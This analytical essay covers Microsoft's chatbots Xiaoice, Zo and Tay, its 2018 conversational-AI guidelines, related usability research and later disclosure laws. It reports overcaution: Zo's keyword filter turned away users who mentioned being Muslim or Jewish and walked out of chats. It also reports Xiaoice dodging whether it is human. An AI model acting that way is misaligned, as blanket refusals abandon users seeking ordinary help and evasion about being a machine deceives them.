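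Whether Chinese censorship protected Xiaoice is harder to assess. Microsoft confirmed in November 2016 that its own filters on Xiaoice covered "a range of topics", but would not say whether these included politics (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*). Reporters had already found the chatbot evasive about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 and about a nickname for President Xi Jinping. When one question included the words "topple the Communist Party", it answered, "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab". Political censorship would not necessarily stop racist or sexual abuse, which was most of Tay's trouble.

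In August 2017 the internet company Tencent removed Xiaoice and another firm's bot, BabyQ, from its QQ messaging service. Screenshots had shown Xiaoice telling users that its dream was to go to America, and BabyQ answering "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Tencent confirmed the removal to Reuters but gave no reason beyond "adjustments", as Firstpost's *Chinese chatbots re-educated to answer sensitive questions about the country* (2017) reported. Xiaoice's WeChat version soon began telling people who asked about politics that it was "too young to understand".

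A chatbot that said it wanted to visit America would not have caused a scandal on American Twitter. Culture and politics therefore affect which replies cause a scandal, but they do not explain why Tay's safeguards were so weak. Zo also weakens a purely cultural explanation, because it talked to Americans for more than two years without a failure like Tay's. However, Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, so Zo may never have faced the same pressure.

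### Zo and its topic filters

Zo began on the messaging app Kik and later appeared on Facebook Messenger, Skype and other services, until Microsoft closed it in 2019. Like Tay, it imitated a teenage girl, but it avoided politics from the start. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot* that when asked about Donald Trump, Zo replied that it did not discuss politics because people could say "awful things" when they did.

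A Quartz writer chatted with Zo on and off for more than a year and reported in *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* that certain words set off a refusal wherever they appeared. Zo responded to "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and asked what had happened, but answered "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" with "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion". If the user kept pressing, Zo left the conversation, in one case with "like im better than u bye".

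The filter was inconsistent about religion. Zo brushed off a user who said that a song had played at their bar mitzvah, but chatted normally with one who mentioned going to church on Sunday. The Quartz writer objected that a bot presented to teenagers as a friend was turning away Jewish and Muslim users for mentioning their own lives. The evidence is one person's conversations, but the paired messages show that the refusal depended on the word "Muslim", even though the user had said nothing hostile.

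Microsoft defended the design as a way to protect Zo from exploitation and said it was working to reduce bias. After Quartz asked for comment, Zo's responses to a few terms became somewhat milder. When a user mentioned "Jews" or "Arabs", Zo tried to change the subject, though it still eventually ended the conversation.

Some offensive replies still got past Zo's filter. In 2017, in its fourth message to a BuzzFeed News reporter, Zo answered a question about health care by calling the Quran "very violent". It also offered an opinion on Osama bin Laden's capture when the reporter typed only bin Laden's name. These failures suggest that the filter mainly looked for listed words in users' messages and did not reliably check Zo's replies before they were sent. Microsoft said such replies were rare and that it had acted to stop them.

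Other companies had found less drastic protections. Pandorabots, which hosts chatbots, let its bots remember personal details within a conversation but required a human supervisor to approve anything they would repeat to everyone. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that 4chan users had tried several times to corrupt its bot Mitsuku and failed. Cheng's pizza demonstration used much the same check. It prevents users from teaching a bot abuse but still lets them mention their religion, although a supervisor must have time to review what they teach.

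### The objection to rewarding long conversations

Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Zo's controversial answers, which included calling a religion's holy book violent, would not encourage people to keep talking to the bot. That is an odd objection to such a remark, but it fits how the company measured Xiaoice.

The examples that Xiaoice's designers used to train its ranking program also favor replies that are likely to keep the conversation going. For a user who says "I have a pain in my stomach", asking whether they have been drinking hot water scores 1. "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" gets the top score of 2 because it is more likely to keep the user talking. A friend might say either, but the second could delay someone who needs to see a doctor.

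Zhou and colleagues warned that Xiaoice's "perfect" personality could give people unrealistic expectations and that some might become addicted. They set a 30-minute limit on sessions to force breaks, and proposed that the bot suggest going to bed if someone starts a long conversation at 2 am. They also wrote that designers should never confuse users about whether they are talking to a machine. Yet in the first conversation they present, a user asks Xiaoice whether it is human and it replies, "you'll know it after chatting with me more".

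Many users evidently valued Xiaoice's company. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) cites feedback that conversations with it gave people a more positive outlook and a sense of belonging. This feedback deserves some weight, but it comes from people who chose to respond, and it cannot show whether heavy users would have been better off seeing friends. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in users' attachment to its chatbots. Rinna could detect a need during a conversation and send the user a grocery coupon, and Zhou and colleagues reported that its coupons led to purchases much more often than ordinary advertising channels did.

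In Microsoft's December 2015 collection of forecasts, Kate Crawford, then a researcher at the company, predicted that by 2026 agents like Xiaoice would play such a trusted part in people's lives that society would require them to have "the same ethical and legal relationships" as doctors, lawyers and therapists. Cheng, in the same collection, expected conversation assistants to blur how people think about their relationships, but she did not mention ethical or legal duties.

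People now confide in chatbots, but the companies that run them mostly don't have the duties of a therapist, who cannot sell patients' confidences when closing a practice. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters as friends or partners, faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported. It put its platform up for auction, and 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. The company announced in December that a buyer had bid more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Adults' data will go to the buyer with the platform, while the accounts and data of users under 18 will not.

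## Designing bots for businesses and the ten guidelines of 2018

In August 2018 Cheng told Risman that companies came to Microsoft mainly for bots that could talk to customers or make internal work easier. Most did not want a bot like Xiaoice. Customers seldom want to talk to a company, she said, and by the time they phone one, something has usually gone wrong. A bot for these customers should solve the problem quickly, whereas an entertainment site may want its users to stay and chat.

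### Cheng's advice to companies

Her main recommendation was that bots hand off conversations to a human worker, an arrangement she calls "person in the loop." She said it was among the most common things Microsoft had companies add to a bot. Her reasons were partly commercial. An insurer may have far less data about its customers' conversations than Microsoft or Google has. If its bot does one thing and refuses everything else, customers learn to expect only that, and the company never finds out what they wanted. If a worker can take over from the bot, the company keeps the customer and sees the request.

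Cheng said that how much persona a bot needs depends on the setting, and gave Skype's translator bot and Progressive's Flo as examples. She added that even Flo's manner could change for a teenage or an older audience.

Cheng said that an instant answer feels unnatural in a text conversation, and that a slow one leaves people wondering whether anything is happening. Microsoft's style guide *Writing for bots* suggests saying "I'm thinking" or showing a typing indicator when a reply is slow. This is honest if the software is still working, but a pause added only to make a bot seem to type is harder to defend, because it encourages users to forget that they are talking to a machine.

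Text conversations also get out of order, as when a reply to someone's first message arrives after they have sent a second. Friends sort this out by saying which message they meant, and Cheng wanted bots to let users do the same.

Almost all of Microsoft's business customers required that their data stay private and be handled in line with rules such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. For Cheng, this meant building AI without "inspecting people's data at all". She presumably meant that Microsoft would not inspect it, since someone at the customer's company has to see the messages for a bot to improve through workers' corrections, as her pizza bot did.

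Risman recalled that chatbots had drawn a lot of criticism a few years earlier, which gave Cheng an opening to discuss Tay. She answered by talking about 1995, when few people chatted online, and did not mention Tay.

Cheng also did not mention it in *Why You Shouldn't Be Afraid of Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2018 essay for TIME. She argued there that people have always had to adapt to computers and that AI would reverse this. Her most interesting point was that people often speak vaguely when they are taking a social risk, as on a date or in a negotiation, and she thought AI would probably need to recognise "when not to help, when not to record, when not to interrupt". This is harder to build than anything she recommended to Risman, since the software would have to infer that nobody wants it, and she proposed no method. The essay offers little reassurance, because Cheng acknowledged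 that leading technologists disagree about AI's pitfalls but did not describe any.

### The ten guidelines

Microsoft published ten guidelines for developers of conversational AI on 14 November 2018. Packt Hub, a technology news site, listed them all. In shortened form they are:

1. State the bot's purpose, and take special care with consequential uses.
2. Be open about the fact that you use bots.
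3. Hand the conversation to a person when it exceeds the bot's competence.
4. Respect cultural norms and guard against misuse.
5. Make the bot reliable.
6. Treat people fairly.
7. Respect users' privacy.
8. Handle data securely.
9. Make the bot accessible.
10. Accept responsibility.

Some of the shorter guidelines take a lot of work to follow. To make a bot reliable, developers have to choose measures of how often it is right and review them as new users arrive. Microsoft's *Make sure your bot respects users' privacy* tells developers to let people see and delete what the bot has stored about them, and to keep only what the bot needs.

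In *Microsoft introduces guidelines for developing responsible conversational AI*, Cheng said that the guidelines were "all about trust". People will not use technology they distrust, and a customer who loses trust in a bot may lose trust in the company behind it. This is a good argument to put to a pizza chain, whose customers can go elsewhere, but it is weaker for a health insurer whose customers get their cover through an employer and cannot easily leave.

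Her post credits lessons from Comic Chat, Cortana and Zo, but neither the post nor the ten headings name Tay. VentureBeat's *Microsoft’s conversational AI has come a long way since Tay* presented the guidelines as part of a more cautious approach that began with Tay's failure. *Summary and resources*, from Microsoft's training course for developers, comes closer than her post to acknowledging that link. It restates the guideline on norms and misuse as making sure that a bot isn't "accidentally evil" and "doubly sure that users can't make it evil".

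### What developers have to build

Four of the guidelines bear most directly on conversation.

Before designing a bot, the developer writes down its purpose, including whom it will benefit, which tasks it will perform and where it will stop. A use is consequential if a wrong or refused answer can seriously affect someone's life, and the guidelines give access to health care, education, employment and finance as examples. Cheng wrote that Microsoft had learned to ask in such cases whether people should be involved to provide "judgement, expertise and empathy". The developer therefore needs a list of requests that the bot must never decide on its own.

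To be open about using a bot, the developer has to show users a notice when a conversation starts and provide an easily found explanation of the bot's limits, including what may happen if it makes a mistake. Cheng's post also covers conversations that a bot and a worker share. The display should then show which of them is writing, or the opening notice soon becomes misleading.

In Microsoft's *Transition conversations from bot to human*, a bot hands the conversation to a person when it doesn't understand the user or when the request requires a human action. The guidelines add a third trigger, the user asking for a person. The developer has to detect each trigger and should send the worker the conversation so far, so that the customer doesn't have to start again. The company also has to pay people to answer, because a "talk to a person" button with nobody at the other end would make users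 feel trapped, which the guidelines warn about.

Guarding against misuse requires the most safeguards. Microsoft's *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms* assumes that "any system that can be exploited will be exploited". It tells developers to limit the bot to a narrow subject, publish and enforce a code of conduct, give users a way to report abuse, filter both users' messages and the bot's replies, and have human moderators handle borderline cases. For a bot that will work in another culture, it recommends a diverse team and often a translator. A filter on replies would have caught many of Tay's worst tweets, including those that users dictated.

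In the same text, Microsoft advises developers to avoid controversial topics as far as possible. It lists bullying, drugs, alcohol and tobacco among the sensitive topics. Cheng's own example was a pizza bot, which can stay away from race, gender, religion and politics without any loss to its customers. Zo similarly turned away a user who said they were bullied for being Muslim. Microsoft allows for bots that need to discuss such subjects, but asks developers to treat them as consequential uses.

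### A health insurance bot

Suppose an insurer builds a bot to explain what its plans cover. The bot opens by telling customers that it is an automated assistant, that it can make mistakes, and that they can ask for a person at any time.

A customer asks whether her plan pays for physiotherapy. The bot checks who she is, looks up the plan, tells her how many sessions it covers and links to the clause. She replies that she meant her son's plan. The bot needs to let her change that one detail without starting again. Cheng described this kind of correction to Risman.

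Another user types a racial slur and tells the bot to repeat it. The filter on incoming messages flags the text, and the bot declines without quoting the slur and offers to continue with the coverage question. If the abuse continues, the bot sends the conversation to a moderator. It shouldn't just end the chat, because the user may be furious about a refused claim and still need an answer.

The filter must take context into account, not just words. "I was attacked for being Muslim, do you cover counselling?" is an ordinary question for this bot, and so is one about help with quitting tobacco. The developer should test the filter on messages like these as well as on abusive ones.

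A third customer writes that the plan has stopped covering his insulin and asks whether he can halve the dose until his appeal is decided. The bot can explain how appeals work, but it must not advise him on the dose. It should tell him this and transfer him immediately to a qualified clinician, while a claims worker takes up the appeal. In case he writes at three in the morning, the bot needs prepared instructions for reaching urgent medical help. Microsoft's *Introduction* to the training course describes a similar problem, in which a patient's messages to a health-care bot suggest a serious infection. The developer has to get such cases to a professional while keeping the patient's data private.

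The hand-off works only if the bot recognises that the question is beyond it. If it mistakes the insulin message for a routine question about coverage, it will answer confidently and nobody at the insurer will know. The developer can estimate how often this happens by running the bot on a large set of real questions that clinicians have labelled. Someone then has to decide how many misses are acceptable, and the guidelines set no figure.

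Microsoft's advice is also inconsistent about whom a bot serves. Its style guide says the bot works on behalf of the customer and is not there for Microsoft's benefit. Cheng's post says a bot deals with customers "on behalf of your organization". An insurer's bot cannot always serve both, because the company saves money when a customer never learns about the appeals process.

### Microsoft's own example

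In 2019 Microsoft described how its marketing team used the guidelines to build an assistant that emailed potential customers to find out whether they were interested in its products. Microsoft's *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI* covers three of the ten guidelines. To follow the guideline on purpose, the team wrote a document setting out the assistant's tasks, technical needs and business goals. To follow the one on reliability, it monitored measures on a dashboard, such as how accurately the assistant determined what customers wanted.

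The assistant flagged a conversation for hand-off to a worker when a reply was too long or complex to interpret, or when nobody had programmed it to handle the request. Microsoft gave the example of a student who wanted information but did not intend to buy anything. The worker could then answer the student or tell the assistant what to do next, and could use phrases from the exchange to train it.

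This is a sensible account of how a team used the guidelines in planning, but it gives no results, so readers cannot tell whether the assistant made fewer mistakes because of them. A sales email is also an easier case than the health and employment uses Cheng had singled out. The worker replied to the student "through the assistant", and Microsoft does not say whether recipients knew they were dealing with a bot, or knew when a person had taken over.

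### Guidelines that practitioners tried out

The ten guidelines are voluntary and contain no measurable thresholds. Two companies could claim a "seamless" hand-off even if one connected customers in ten seconds and the other in an hour. Cheng said the guidelines drew on Microsoft's experience and on what it had heard from customers, but she reported no test of them.

Other Microsoft researchers, with a colleague from the University of Washington, did test a set of guidelines. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) started with 168 recommendations from products, articles and research papers. They grouped these into 35 concepts and cut the list to 20. Eleven members of the team then each spent an hour looking for examples in products, which led the team to merge, drop or split some items, leaving 18.

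Next, 49 design practitioners tried the 18 guidelines on 20 popular products, including music recommenders, navigation apps and voice assistants. Each participant took one feature and looked for places where it followed or broke each guideline. After the researchers had removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 responses remained:

| Participants' judgement | Number |
|---|---|
| The product follows the guideline | 313 |
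| The product breaks it | 277 |
| Neutral | 89 |
| The guideline does not apply | 106 |

The researchers reworded nine guidelines that had confused people and showed both versions to 11 experts, who preferred the new wording in eight cases.

This process removed some of what Cheng's guidelines emphasise. Amershi and colleagues discarded "build trust" as too vague to design for, and "establish that the bot is not human" as too specific to one kind of AI. They merged the advice to fall back on a human into a broader rule that a system should do less when it is uncertain. They also banned conjunctions so that designers could say clearly whether a product followed a rule. "Respects relevant cultural norms and guards against misuse" would have failed that requirement, since a bot can easily do one without the other.

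The researchers tested whether the guidelines were relevant and clear, but not whether following them makes a product safer or better. They recruited the practitioners through mailing lists at one large software company. None of the ten product categories was a text chatbot. The closest was voice assistants, which participants tested by setting a reminder, and this category drew the most "does not apply" answers. Participants also found the guidelines on social norms and bias the least clear of the 18, and one asked who defines what is unfair. Testing therefore did not fix the vagueness on these topics, which are also where Cheng's list is vaguest.

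Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page now offers the 18 with a workbook and a library of design examples.

Cheng's post anticipated some of this criticism. She called her guidelines "a work in progress", asked for feedback and wrote that Microsoft had more questions than answers. That is a reasonable defence of publishing early, when companies were already building bots and asking for help. The defence would be stronger if Microsoft had later reported what it learned. The 2019 account adds an illustration and a training module but mentions no changes to the guidelines.

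### Which guidelines have become law

*Responsible bots*, the page where Microsoft published the guidelines, warned developers that the guidelines were not legal advice and that the law was changing fast. The GDPR already made privacy and data security legal duties in the EU, and disclosure has since become one too.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, as the website SAIG explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026). The EU postponed other parts of the Act but not this duty. Only systems already on the market had longer, until 2 December 2026, to meet the separate requirement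 to mark AI-generated content, as the law firm CMS notes.

California had passed a narrower law before Cheng's announcement. From July 2019, bots on platforms with more than 10 million monthly US visitors had to disclose that they were not human if they were trying to sell something or influence a vote, according to VentureBeat's *Free speech fears about California's bot bill are overblown*. A second California law, SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots. It requires disclosure where a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human, and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. As signed, it exempts bots used only for customer service, so it would not cover the insurer's bot.

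Neither the EU's disclosure duty nor California's 2019 law gives the man with the insulin question a right to speak to a person. The AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, but the EU has deferred those requirements, and even under them a customer might not be able to reach the staff who oversee the system.

Disclosure also does less for people who use agents, which act as well as talk. If the insurer's bot cancels a customer's policy by mistake, knowing that it is a machine doesn't help the customer. The guidelines on reliability and responsibility apply to such a mistake in general terms. The hand-off is designed for conversations that go beyond the bot's competence, but an agent can do damage in a conversation that seems to be going well. The developer has to limit what the agent may do, record its actions, and make it ask before doing anything hard to undo.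 The pizza bot of 2016 already asked customers to confirm an order before sending it.
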